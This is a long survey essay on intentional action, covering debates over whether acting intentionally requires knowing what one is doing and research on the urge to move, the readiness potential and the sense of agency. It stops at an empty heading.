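The early version of the theory had other gaps. Davidson had hoped to do without intentions as separate states, so that acting with an intention was just acting from the right desire and belief. But someone can intend to retire to the coast in ten years, and no action exists yet for her desires and beliefs to explain. Davidson later accepted that intentions are states in their own right. The theory also has trouble explaining some failures. Pacherie repeats an example in which Brutus correctly believes that Caesar is on his left and that a stab in the chest would kill him, and then misses. He failed because he made the wrong movement, not because he had a false belief, and the theory covers only desires and beliefs.

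### Intentions before and during an action

John Searle pointed out that someone can act intentionally without having decided to beforehand. For example, he might be sitting in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly get up and pace about the room. In *Intentionality* (1983), he therefore distinguished a prior intention, which someone forms before acting, from an intention in action, which accompanies the movement. The pacing has only an intention in action. Hubert Dreyfus objected that much skilled activity involves no representation of a goal at all.

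Other philosophers make a similar distinction by time. Alfred Mele calls an intention for later "distal" and an intention to act now "proximal". Pacherie (2006) argues in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions* that two kinds are too few, and adds a third that guides the details of the movement.

Her example is a trip to the hairdresser. The distal intention, formed days earlier, describes the action only in general terms. It needn't specify which bus to take, because the agent doesn't yet know where she will be when the time comes. The proximal intention fits the plan to her actual situation, including this bus, that stop and eventually "pushing this door". It works at the speed of conscious perception and thought, so she can use it to check whether her method is succeeding and whether it has unwelcome effects. Someone hurrying to surprise a friend by being on time for once may realize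 she would have to drive dangerously, and give up. The motor intention turns what the agent sees into commands for the limbs. It operates on much shorter timescales, often too brief for conscious thought to play any part.

The level at which someone intends to grasp a doorknob depends on the situation and the person's skill. The distal intention needn't include the grasp, since a person can plan a visit to a salon without knowing what kind of door it has. The proximal intention may include it if the knob sticks, or if the person is a child still learning how knobs work. A practised adult's proximal intention is probably just to get through the door, with only a motor intention specifying the grasp.

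A motor intention may specify things that are not intentional in Anscombe's sense. If we ask the woman why she is turning the knob, she will give her reason at once, that she is opening the door. But she didn't choose the distance between her fingers for a reason, and if we ask why she spread them eight centimetres apart, she will say she didn't know she had. It is less clear whether she knew she was turning the knob before we asked.

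### The case for requiring knowledge

Anscombe thought that agents know their intentional actions in a special way, without observing themselves. She called this practical knowledge. A woman walking to the kitchen doesn't work out where she is going by watching her feet. Anscombe also borrowed a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Philosophers still argue about what she meant, but one of her examples gives the general idea. The director of a building project can't see the site and gets no reports from it. If the workers do exactly as he orders, he knows what they are building because he ordered it, whereas a visitor would know by looking.

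The requirement that grew out of this view has stronger and weaker versions. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, formulate a cautious one, on which anyone who is doing something intentionally either knows or is aware that she is doing it. The knowledge must be under the same description as the action. If a man is intentionally sawing a plank, he must know that he is sawing a plank.

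Anscombe's test suggests a short argument for this:

1. If someone is doing something intentionally, the question "Why?" applies to it.
2. The question does not apply if she can truthfully say that she was not aware of doing it.
3. So if she is doing it intentionally, she is aware of doing it.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. One example doesn't show that unawareness always rules out intention, which is the point in dispute, even though it would certainly be strange for a man with a saw in his hand to say that he didn't know he was sawing.

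Will Small and Ben Wolfson have offered a more ambitious argument, which Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, reconstructs. It begins with processes in general. A stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if somebody stops it halfway. But if I flick it just hard enough to move it a few centimetres, it was never rolling to the bottom. Adapted to a woman called Ann who is walking to the shop, the argument runs roughly like this:

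1. Ann is walking to the shop only if her arrival would be no accident, so that she will get there unless something interferes.
2. Because she is doing it intentionally, what makes her arrival no accident is her own plan, together with her knowing how to carry it out.
3. To have such a plan, she must represent herself as walking to the shop, which puts her in a position to believe that she is.
4. This belief is true, and it is no accident that it is true, because the plan and the know-how behind it are what is getting her there.
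5. A belief that is true by no accident is knowledge.
6. So Ann knows, or can know, that she is walking to the shop.

Piñeros Glasscock would grant every step except the fifth. He compares action with seeing. A traveller who looks at a real barn in a field otherwise full of convincing fakes sees the barn, and his visual experience matches it by no accident, since the barn is producing the experience. But many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing. So the link with the world that is enough for seeing may be too weak for knowing. If the same is true of intentional action, Ann's plan could be good enough for her to act on without being good enough to give her knowledge.

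### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's counterexample is a man who is trying to make ten copies of what he is writing by pressing hard on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets. He doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson says that if the man is in fact making ten legible copies, he is certainly making them intentionally. If that is right, the man does something intentionally without knowing or even believing that he is doing it.

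Davidson himself kept part of the requirement. He thought the agent must know what he is doing under at least one description, and the man knows that he is writing and trying to make copies. On this view, the agent needs to know only of something fairly basic that is the means to the rest. This deals with the example, but it means the agent need not know of each thing he does intentionally.

Kieran Setiya instead requires a weaker attitude. The man doesn't need to know or fully believe that he is making ten copies, as long as he is more confident of it than he would otherwise be. This is plausible here, because a man who thought that pressing hard made no difference would have no reason to press hard.

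Michael Thompson defends the original requirement by distinguishing doing something from having done it. Normally someone who makes ten copies can check the bottom sheet and, if it is blank, start again with a sharper pencil. Checking and starting again are part of making ten copies, and he can know throughout that he is making them, even if his first attempt fails. Thompson compares a man who has only one chance and can't check to someone who buys a lottery ticket. He may hope for ten copies and get them, but that is not the sort of success Anscombe was writing about. Small agrees, and adds that such a man can aspire to make ten copies at once but perhaps can't intend to.

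A further reply, suggested by Anscombe's own account, is that when an agent's idea of what she is doing fails to match what happens, the fault may lie in her performance. Anscombe contrasts a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the detective writes "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list. But if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. Kevin Falvey gives the example of someone who means to make Irish Breakfast tea but is spooning Darjeeling into the pot. When he finds out, he discovers that he was making a mistake, not that he was intentionally making Darjeeling.

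This is a good point about authority, but it doesn't answer Davidson. His man with the carbon paper succeeds without confidently believing that he is succeeding, which is different from the case of Falvey's tea-maker, who is confident but makes a mistake in what he does. Thompson's reply is more relevant, since it seems right about any project that leaves time for checking and repair. But it treats an action with a single chance of success as close to a lottery, and many such actions are nothing like one.

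### Batters and absent-minded drivers

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, illustrate this with better examples than Davidson's. In the 2003 baseball season Albert Pujols batted .359, against a major league average of .263, which means he got a hit in a little over a third of his official attempts. Suppose he intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, and gets it with a superbly controlled swing. It seems absurd to deny that he did this intentionally, because he did exactly what he had spent years learning to do. But someone who fails almost two times in three hardly knows, in the middle of a swing, that this is one of the successes.

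Their explanation is that an agent can succeed intentionally even if she could easily have failed, provided that her success owes enough to her control, whereas a belief counts as knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. They think such successes are common. A professional golfer holes an eight-foot putt a little over half the time. A cook trying to crack an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl often fails, but sometimes does it just as she meant to.

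Defenders of the requirement could answer that knowledge doesn't need to be so secure, but then they would have to give up a widely held view about why lucky guesses aren't knowledge. They could also say that Pujols is intentionally swinging and trying to get a hit, but not intentionally getting one. This is hard to accept, since a large share of human achievements would then not be intentional. John Schwenkler, in his guide to Anscombe's book, concedes that her claim has exceptions but calls the circumstances "decidedly unusual", though the examples of the egg and the putt suggest that they aren't.

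In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese use a case of luck to argue that intentional action does require knowledge. Fred has to type a ten-digit code to stop a reactor exploding. He has no idea what the code is, but he types the first ten digits that occur to him and they happen to be correct. Beddor and Pavese say he didn't type the correct code intentionally because it wasn't under his control, and they take control to require knowing what one is doing. A simpler explanation is that Fred has no ability to find the code, so his success owes nothing to skill. Pujols also lacks knowledge but has a great deal of skill, which suggests that skill or control explains both cases.

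Habit raises a different problem, because the agent may have no belief about what she is doing. Sarah Paul describes someone driving "on autopilot" who signals left out of habit without realising it. Signalling is easy for her, so this is not a case of trying something difficult with an uncertain result. One reply is that she knows unconsciously that she is signalling. This is a reasonable account of habits in general, since people know many things that they are not thinking about at any given moment. But in Paul's version the driver could find out only by looking at the dashboard, as a passenger would, and it is then difficult to see what her practical knowledge consists in.

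So either she signalled intentionally without knowing it, or the signalling wasn't intentional. The second option is easier to accept here than it would be for Pujols, because she may be driving home intentionally, and know that she is, while some of the steps happen automatically.

### Cleaning with dirty water

Piñeros Glasscock has another objection to the requirement, which doesn't depend on sharing his intuitions about copies or home runs. He adapts an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson against "luminous" conditions. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that she is. Williamson argues that even feeling cold isn't luminous. Someone who warms up very slowly on a chilly morning reaches a moment when she still just barely feels cold, and she can't tell it from the next moment, when she doesn't. According to Williamson, her belief at the first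 moment that she feels cold is true, but too close to being false to be knowledge.

In the practical version, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from a river. At noon the water is perfectly clean, but it grows gradually dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floor. Sisyphus mops throughout. Divide the time into milliseconds. Let *C*(*i*) mean that he is intentionally cleaning the floor at moment *i*, and let *K*(*i*) mean that he knows it. The argument is then:

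1. *C*(0). At noon he is intentionally cleaning the floor.
2. If *C*(*i*), then *K*(*i*). This is the knowledge requirement.
3. If *K*(*i*), then *C*(*i* + 1). If he were no longer cleaning a millisecond later, his belief would have been too close to error to count as knowledge.
4. So if *C*(*i*), then *C*(*i* + 1), and by repetition *C*(*n*) for every later moment, including midnight.

But by midnight he is only spreading filth, so one of the premises must be false. Piñeros Glasscock rejects the second.

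The difference between doing and having done doesn't save the view. Saying that Sisyphus is still cleaning the floor at midnight, but not succeeding, would stretch the idea of an action in progress too far. A person can't be crossing a road in a desert when the nearest road is many kilometres away, however firmly she intends to cross one.

Another possible reply is that practical knowledge differs from the knowledge that one is cold. A commenter on the Blog of the APA (2018) points out that Williamson's argument relies on cases in which finding out whether something is true doesn't affect whether it is true, and asks whether practical knowledge has the same structure. In a related objection to Williamson's original argument, Selim Berker argues in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that it works only if a person's beliefs about a condition can diverge radically from the condition itself, even after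 ideal reflection, which believers in luminous mental states would never grant. This may be a serious objection for feelings, but it helps much less with mopping, because the state of the water doesn't depend on what Sisyphus thinks or intends.

Piñeros Glasscock makes the same point with Anscombe's building director. Suppose the electrician obeys every order perfectly, but all the other workers are incompetent or rebellious. The director's order made his belief about the wiring true, but the belief still isn't knowledge, because he would have believed the same about the plumbing and been wrong.

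Beddor and Pavese give a more precise reply. On their version, someone who is intentionally cleaning must know that she is cleaning, but needn't know that she is doing so intentionally. Sisyphus's knowledge at one moment then implies only that he is cleaning at the next, not that he is cleaning intentionally, so the argument can't be repeated from moment to moment. As they acknowledge, there must still be a last moment at which he is intentionally cleaning, followed by one at which he is still cleaning but no longer intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning. His skill, his purpose and the movement of the mop can all stay the same, which makes it odd that his action should stop being intentional at that point.

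They also have to say that no kind of action is always intentional. Anscombe thought greeting always was. If she is right, the chain can start again with someone whose greetings become fainter through a long day, because each greeting would still be intentional. Beddor and Pavese reply with the case of Glen, a traveller. A mischievous taxi driver has told him to greet people by waving his left hand, which is an insult in that country. Glen confuses left and right, waves with the correct hand, and greets an acquaintance by luck. They say that he greets her but doesn't do so intentionally. This reply is persuasive about greeting, but their version still conflicts with the case of Pujols, who doesn't seem to know even that he is getting a hit.

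Davidson's weaker requirement also fails as a strict rule if Piñeros Glasscock is right. A blindfolded person might keep moving a finger while a drug gradually paralyses it. At some stage she would still be moving it without knowing that she is, and there may be no more basic description under which she knows what she is doing. He argues that "trying to move it" doesn't provide one, since a person who is dozing off also stops trying by degrees. But these are borderline cases, and Davidson's requirement works well in clearer ones. Pujols knows that he is swinging, and the absent-minded driver knows that she is driving. Setiya's requirement handles Pujols but has difficulty with the driver, who seems to have no confidence that she is signalling. The most defensible claim is therefore that people who act intentionally nearly always know something of what they are doing. Since a capacity can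 sometimes fail to fulfil its function, this claim fits Piñeros Glasscock's own suggestion that the will has the function of producing practical knowledge, much as perception has the function of producing knowledge of one's surroundings.

### What people say when asked

Vekony and colleagues tested whether people without philosophical training accept the requirement. In each of two studies, they recruited 250 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of five short stories and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the agent knew he or she was doing something, was aware of doing it, and did it intentionally.

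The first study was about skill. In one story, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, takes a shot in a gym. As the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every other sound, so he can't tell that the shot went in. The other stories were similar, but about golf, hockey, pool and air hockey. The second study was about habit. In one story, Suzy locks her front door every morning, but today she is so preoccupied that she locks it without being aware of it, and has to walk back from her car to check. In the other stories, she turns off a coffee machine or a heater, turns on an oven, or kisses her son goodbye at preschool.

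| Average rating (midpoint 4) | Did it intentionally | Knew | Was aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled actions, 250 people | 5.06 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Habitual actions, 250 people | 4.88 | 3.32 | 3.05 |

The ratings for "intentionally" were reliably above the midpoint in every story except the golf one, where the average was 4.40. In the second study, a surprising number of people rated Suzy's knowledge or awareness at 4 or more, although the story said she was completely unaware. Vekony and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them. This left 133 people, just over half, who rated both statements below the midpoint. Their average for "intentionally" was 4.38, which was only slightly above the midpoint, though the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

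Vekony and colleagues write that a majority called the actions intentional while denying knowledge and awareness, but they report averages, not the percentage of people who gave this combination of answers. An average slightly above the midpoint doesn't guarantee a majority, because a smaller group that agrees strongly can outweigh a larger one that disagrees mildly.

The stories are also open to other readings. Andy had finished his part when the ball left his hands, and he presumably knew that he was shooting. He lacked knowledge only of the result. The statement about knowledge also described what he was doing ("was sinking"), while the statement about intention described what he had done ("sank"), and Thompson would say that this mixes up action in progress with completed action. The stories about Suzy are more relevant, but a reader may suspect that she noticed the lock and then forgot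 it, which would explain why so many people allowed her some knowledge.

Results like these are evidence about how people use the word "intentionally", and a philosopher who claims to be analysing the ordinary concept has to explain them. Piñeros Glasscock reports that his own surveys with similar cases came out the same way, although he doesn't readily share the intuition. The results can't show that ordinary speakers are right, or rule out that the actions people know about form an important class of their own. Wolfson accepts that, on his view, we do fewer things intentionally than most people think.

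Whether an action does good or harm also affects these judgements. In an earlier study, Alessandro Lanteri asked people about a chief executive who launched a product without knowing how it would affect the environment. When the product did harm, 58% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it did good, only 7% said he had helped it intentionally. Vekony and colleagues used stories with no moral outcome to avoid this effect, and they add that it isn't clear what else could be misleading people.

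### Actions that only look intentional

Carruthers thinks that people have a faculty for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, and that it works so smoothly and automatically that they apply it where it doesn't belong, even to themselves. His examples include panic, habits and fast skilled actions. If he is right, people may call Suzy's action intentional because they can't help seeing a purpose in it.

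Someone who grinds coffee every morning stumbles into the kitchen, and the sight of it sets off a practised sequence of reaching for the pot, the grinder and the beans. If asked why she is grinding the beans, she says she wanted coffee and knew she had to grind them first. Carruthers says her explanation is false, because she had those reasons when she was forming the habit, but this morning she had no goal of making coffee in mind, consciously or unconsciously.

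He supports this with an example of a slip. Someone goes upstairs on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors from the bathroom, switches on the light, and finds himself brushing his teeth, because the light has set off his bedtime routine. This shows that a familiar cue can start a sequence of purposeful-looking movements without any current reason for them. It doesn't show that reasons have no effect when nothing goes wrong. The woman making coffee does want coffee, and if she would have left the grinder alone on a morning when she wanted tea, her wanting coffee made a difference to what she did.

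Carruthers's example of a fast action is a tennis player returning a serve of more than 125 miles an hour. The ball reaches the player in about half a second, and Carruthers says that visual information takes almost that long to get from the retina to consciousness. The player may explain afterwards that he saw heavy topspin coming to his backhand and decided to play across the court. If he means that he consciously saw the spin and consciously decided before hitting the ball, he is probably wrong. But he walked onto the court intending to return serves, and he can have returned this one intentionally without consciously deciding on the stroke.

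The warning weakens one use of Anscombe's test. If people invent reasons so easily, a ready answer to "Why?" can't prove that they acted for the reason they give. An Anscombean could reply that the answer is meant only to say what the action is for, not to report a mental event that came before it. On this reading, the test still distinguishes the two habits. The man in the bathroom, if asked why he was brushing his teeth, would say that he hadn't realised he was. The woman with the grinder would say that she was making coffee, and she would probably go on to make it.

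## What people are aware of when they move, and how that awareness arises

The woman grinding her coffee can say why she is doing it. She may also be aware of an urge to reach for the grinder, of her arm moving, of its speed and direction, and of being the one who moves it. These kinds of awareness usually occur together, but electrical stimulation of the brain can produce some of them without the others.

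Surgeons sometimes pass a weak current through part of an awake patient's brain to find out what that part does. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies that used this method. When Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, patients reported an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen. Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated an area further back, in the parietal cortex, and their patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, the patients believed that they had moved, although their muscles had not contracted. Stimulating the premotor cortex made limbs and mouths move, but the patients denied having moved.

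### Timing the urge

The best-known experiment on the urge to move is described in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). Students watched a spot of light go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, they flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In other trials they reported when they actually moved, or when they felt a faint pulse on the hand that came at an unpredictable time. The pulse was a check on how accurately they used the clock.

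Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow drift in voltage that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. It can begin a second or more before a movement when the person chooses the timing. The drift is too faint to measure reliably in one trial, so Libet and colleagues averaged it over forty movements. They had usable data from five students.

On average, the students reported wanting to move 204 milliseconds before their muscles became active, and moving 86 milliseconds before. They reported feeling the pulse 47 milliseconds before it arrived. Libet and colleagues treated this as a measure of bias, and subtracting it puts the urge at about 150 milliseconds before the movement. When the students said that they had not planned any of the movements, the readiness potential started about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, and so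 about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. When they had planned some of them, it started about 800 milliseconds before the reported urge.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before people are aware of any decision to act. Libet thought they might still have time to veto the movement after becoming aware of the urge.

The clock is a rather crude instrument. The average time of the urge ranged from 54 to 422 milliseconds before the movement in different series. When Dominik and colleagues later repeated the whole experiment without the same training on the pulse, the reported urge came 105 milliseconds later than in the original. According to Triggiani and colleagues, a meta-analysis of almost forty studies found that the interval between the reported urge and the reported movement was 28 milliseconds longer when the instructions mentioned an "urge"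 than when they mentioned an "intention". But errors of this size are too small to account for a gap of 350 milliseconds.

It is less clear what the students were timing. The experimenters described the experience to them as "wanting", but also as an "urge", "intention" or "decision". Alfred Mele, who co-wrote the review, points out that these are different. A person can want to go to two parties on the same evening, but once she intends to go to one, the matter is settled. If the students were timing an urge, the result does not show when they formed an intention.

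*The performance of mind* (2026) argues that Libet's participants had consciously decided to flex a finger before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This is a fair point about the plan as a whole, but it doesn't show whether anything conscious started each particular movement, which was Libet's question.

A different method gives a much earlier time. Matsuhashi and Hallett played tones at random while people moved whenever they chose, and told them to cancel a movement if they were already thinking of making it when they heard a tone. They estimated from the pattern of the remaining movements that the intention became conscious 1.42 seconds before the movement. Triggiani and colleagues suggest that at this stage people can detect an intention only if something prompts them to look for it. The readiness potential still began earlier,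 2.17 seconds before the movement.

### A threshold and random fluctuations

Both experiments compare the time of an experience with the start of the readiness potential, which makes sense only if something relevant starts at that point. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, doubted that anything relevant does. They proposed that when someone has to move, but not at any set time, her motor system stays fairly close to the threshold for moving until random fluctuations carry it over.

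In their model, a level of activity *a* changes over each short interval of time Δ*t* by

Δ*a* = (*I* − *ka*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving at some point, *k* sets how fast activity leaks away, *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the strength of the noise. Without noise, the activity would rise to *I*/*k* and stay there. For example, if *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, it would settle at 0.2, and with a threshold of 0.3 the person would never move. Noise makes the activity vary around 0.2 until it happens to reach 0.3.

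The readiness potential may look like a gradual build-up because researchers line up brain recordings on the moment of movement before averaging them. If you took a thousand share prices that rise and fall at random, and lined up their records on the day each first reached £100, the average would climb towards that day even though no event started the climb.

Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely, up to 150 milliseconds before the movement. They then repeated the task with unpredictable clicks, and told people to move as fast as possible when they heard one. If activity fluctuates all the time, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold at the time of the click. The fastest third of responses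 followed a slow drift in voltage that began well before the click, but the slowest third did not. Since nobody could have known when the click was coming, the drift can't have been preparation for it.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. People in the experiment reported feeling the urge an average of 152 milliseconds before moving, so the urge need not come after the decision. But the model doesn't assign the urge a role in causing the movement. Schurger and colleagues distinguish the neural decision from the conscious one and leave open whether the conscious one has any effect.

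Schurger (2018) developed the model further in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time*. As Triggiani and colleagues explain, he assumed that activity first crosses a slightly lower threshold, which warns that a movement is likely. After a long wait the activity tends to climb slowly, so the warning should come earlier relative to the movement. People who had waited longer did report an earlier urge.

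Some evidence suggests that Libet was at least right that brain activity can predict a movement before the person reports an urge to move. Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients and could predict the decision to move with more than 80% accuracy half a second before the reported urge. This doesn't refute the model, since activity that is already near the threshold also predicts a movement. Keller and Heckhausen asked people to count backwards in threes from 3,521 and watched for small movements that they made without noticing. Readiness potentials preceded these movements too, although the potentials were smaller. So whatever the potential reflects, it can occur without a conscious urge.

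### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some studies that used probes instead of the clock had found a readiness potential just when people said they were preparing to move. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that these studies had included trials in which it was already too late to stop the movement. They asked twenty-four students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If a tone sounded first, the students had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move. The researchers classed any press within 200 milliseconds of the tone separately, as a movement the student could no longer prevent.

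In the twenty students who showed a readiness potential, the build-up before the tone was no greater when they said they had been preparing than when they said they hadn't. When the researchers put the unstoppable movements back among the "preparing" trials, a build-up appeared. Reports of preparing were instead related to a drop in certain rhythmic activity over the motor cortex shortly before the tone. Gavenas and colleagues conclude that the early readiness potential doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention, although people may have some access to the fluctuating activity when a question prompts them. Twenty people is a small sample for showing no difference, and one of the researchers is the main author of the fluctuation model. But their explanation of the earlier results is good because it identifies which trials produced them.

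The model is still in dispute. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that a rival model can also explain the shape of the potential and the waiting times. In that model, activity rises to the threshold in a straight line, with a slope that varies randomly between trials. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed definition of volition. Researchers can no longer safely assume that the readiness potential begins with an unconscious decision, but nobody has shown that a conscious urge comes before all the brain activity that leads to a particular movement.

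### Predicting a movement

The students in Libet's experiment reported that they moved before their muscles were active, and for most of them this remained true after allowing for bias. This result deserves more attention than it has had. It would be hard to explain if people felt their movements only through signals from the moving limb, but it makes more sense if the feeling of moving depends partly on a prediction.

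Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, describes the standard account of how the brain makes such predictions. The motor system works out a command that should take the limb from its present state to the desired one. It also keeps an efference copy, which is an internal copy of the command, and uses it as follows:

1. The system has an estimate *x* of the limb's present state, such as its position and speed, and issues a command *u*.
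2. A forward model, which mimics how the limb responds to commands, uses the efference copy to predict the next state: *x*′ = *F*(*x*, *u*).
3. From the predicted state, the system predicts what the senses should register: *p* = *H*(*x*′).
4. A comparator takes the difference between the actual feedback *y* and the predicted feedback. This is the error: *e* = *y* − *p*.

Suppose a woman is reaching for a cup and her hand has travelled 10 centimetres. The next command should move it another 4 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the predicted state is 14 centimetres. If we assume for simplicity that her senses register distance directly, the predicted feedback is also 14 centimetres. But her sleeve catches on the table, and the actual feedback is 13 centimetres. The error is 13 − 14 = −1 centimetre.

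The system shouldn't replace its prediction with the feedback, because the senses are noisy too. If it gives the error a weight of 0.6, its new estimate is 14 + 0.6 × (−1) = 13.4 centimetres. If the hand should reach 18 centimetres in the next tenth of a second, the next command must move it 4.6 centimetres instead of 4 to catch up.

This error is the difference between what happened and what the system predicted, unlike a thermostat's error, which is the difference between the temperature and a goal. Pacherie also describes comparisons with the goal. Comparing the desired state with the predicted one lets the system correct a command before slow feedback arrives, and lets people rehearse a movement without making it. Comparing the desired state with the actual one helps people learn.

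Predictions also help separate what a person does from what happens to her. If the system subtracts the predicted feedback of her own movement from the feedback it receives, what remains probably came from outside. This may be why people feel the effects of their own actions less strongly. *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action* reports an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's right index finger twitch. The same twitch felt weaker when the participant had caused it by a voluntary action than when it followed a passive movement.

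### Losing the feeling or losing the movement

If the feeling of moving comes partly from prediction and partly from feedback, illness should sometimes remove one and leave the other. Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck after an illness at nineteen, a loss of feedback called deafferentation, though his muscles and the nerves that control them still worked. At first he could hardly control his body. Over many months he learned to sit, stand and walk by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement, but he could fall over if the lights went out. He had no doubt that he was the one moving, so a sense of authorship doesn't require feeling the limb move.

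William James quoted a nineteenth-century case in which a man had lost feeling in a limb and couldn't see it. When the man tried to move the limb, the doctor Octave Landry held it still, but the man thought it had gone where he meant to put it. He presumably had a prediction of the movement but no feedback to correct it.

Some stroke patients make a similar mistake with their eyes open. They have a paralysed left arm but insist that it works, and if a doctor asks them to raise it, they may say that they have done so. One explanation is that they still intend and predict the movement, but the comparator fails to register that the feedback doesn't match the prediction. Both parts are necessary, because most people paralysed by a stroke try to move and quickly notice that they can't.

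Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this in 2008 by placing a realistic rubber hand where the patient's paralysed hand would have been. When the rubber hand stayed still, patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say that it had moved if they had just tried to raise their own hand than if they were expecting the experimenter to raise it. Patients who acknowledged their paralysis didn't make this mistake. Neglect of the left side of space, which is common in patients who deny their paralysis, presumably doesn't explain the difference, because it would affect them in both conditions. The result supports the idea that the intention to move affects what these patients think they see, but four patients in each group are too few to confirm it.

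### Why small errors go unnoticed

In the example of the sleeve, the system used an error of one centimetre to change the next command, and the woman didn't need to know about the error for this to happen. Commands and corrections at this level are very brief, and Pacherie thinks they are probably in a form that conscious perception can't use. People become aware of an error when automatic correction repeatedly fails and the task passes to a slower, more deliberate kind of control. This fits experiments in which people correct a distorted movement without noticing the distortion until it becomes quite large.

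Pacherie's three levels of intention suggest another reason. If predictions and comparisons occur at every level, a single reach can involve an error at one level and none at another. The woman's hand was a centimetre short, which was an error in the details of the movement, but she achieved her immediate goal of getting the cup. If her conscious experience depends mainly on whether she reaches that goal, as Pacherie suggests, she would not have noticed the error.

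### Deciding who did it

Comparing predicted with actual feedback can't fully explain the sense of authorship, the feeling that a movement is one's own. A mismatch doesn't always lead people to attribute the movement to somebody or something else. A person who trips on a step gets feedback that she didn't predict, yet she still thinks that she was walking. An error signal indicates that something went wrong, but not whether the cause was clumsiness, a loose stair or a push. A match isn't enough either, since people can accurately predict many events that they do not cause.

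Patients with schizophrenia who have delusions of control raise a further difficulty. One of them said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The psychologist Chris Frith at first thought that such patients lost awareness of their own intentions to act. As Pacherie explains, Frith later accepted that this was inconsistent with their ability to follow an experimenter's instructions and to use feedback about the position of their limbs to correct errors, which requires comparing what they intended with what happened. Locating the fault in one comparison rather than another might save Frith's earlier theory, but then it is too simple to say only that feedback does or doesn't match prediction.

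People with anarchic hand disown their movements in a different way. After damage to the frontal lobe or the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, one hand makes purposeful movements that the patient doesn't want. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman at dinner whose left hand, to her dismay, took some fish bones and put them in her mouth. Such patients feel the hand moving and know it is theirs, but they deny that they are performing its actions, and some hold it down with the other hand.

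Patients with utilisation behaviour, such as the man who wore three pairs of glasses, don't usually complain that their hands are disobeying them, as patients with an anarchic hand do. This may be because an anarchic hand results from damage on one side of the brain, which leaves patients enough plans of their own for the hand to conflict with, while the more extensive damage on both sides in utilisation behaviour leaves few plans to disrupt. The hand reaches and grasps accurately in both disorders, so whether patients own or disown an action seems to depend on how it fits with what they want.

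### Inferring authorship

Daniel Wegner argued that the sense of agency comes mainly from this kind of fit. In his account, people infer that they caused an action if they had a relevant thought just before it, the thought was consistent with the action, and no other cause was apparent.

He and Thalia Wheatley tested the idea in 1999 in a study known as "I Spy". The participant and another person secretly working for the experimenters rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer in slow circles over a picture of many small objects, stopping it about every 30 seconds. The participant heard music and occasional words through headphones.

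On some trials the accomplice steered the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard "swan" thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. She then rated how much she had intended the stop rather than just let it happen. Ratings were higher when the word came five seconds or one second before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after.

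A well-timed thought can therefore make people more inclined to claim an action that somebody else steered. But the experiment was designed to make it hard to tell who was responsible. The participants had their fingers on the board, and on other trials they helped to decide where it stopped. The result doesn't show that people rely on the same kind of inference to know that they have raised their own arm.

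In a later study by Wegner and colleagues, which Pacherie describes, participants looked at themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them stretched out both arms where the participants' own would normally be. Participants felt more control over the arms if they heard an instruction before each movement, but not if they heard it afterwards. This illusion is more surprising because the participants weren't moving at all.

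Pacherie objects that a match between a prior thought and an action is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sense of agency. People do many things out of habit or impulse, without a conscious intention beforehand, and still experience them as their own. And as Eddy Nahmias pointed out, a person can have a relevant thought just before an action, with no other apparent cause, and still not feel that she is the agent.

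### Combining the evidence

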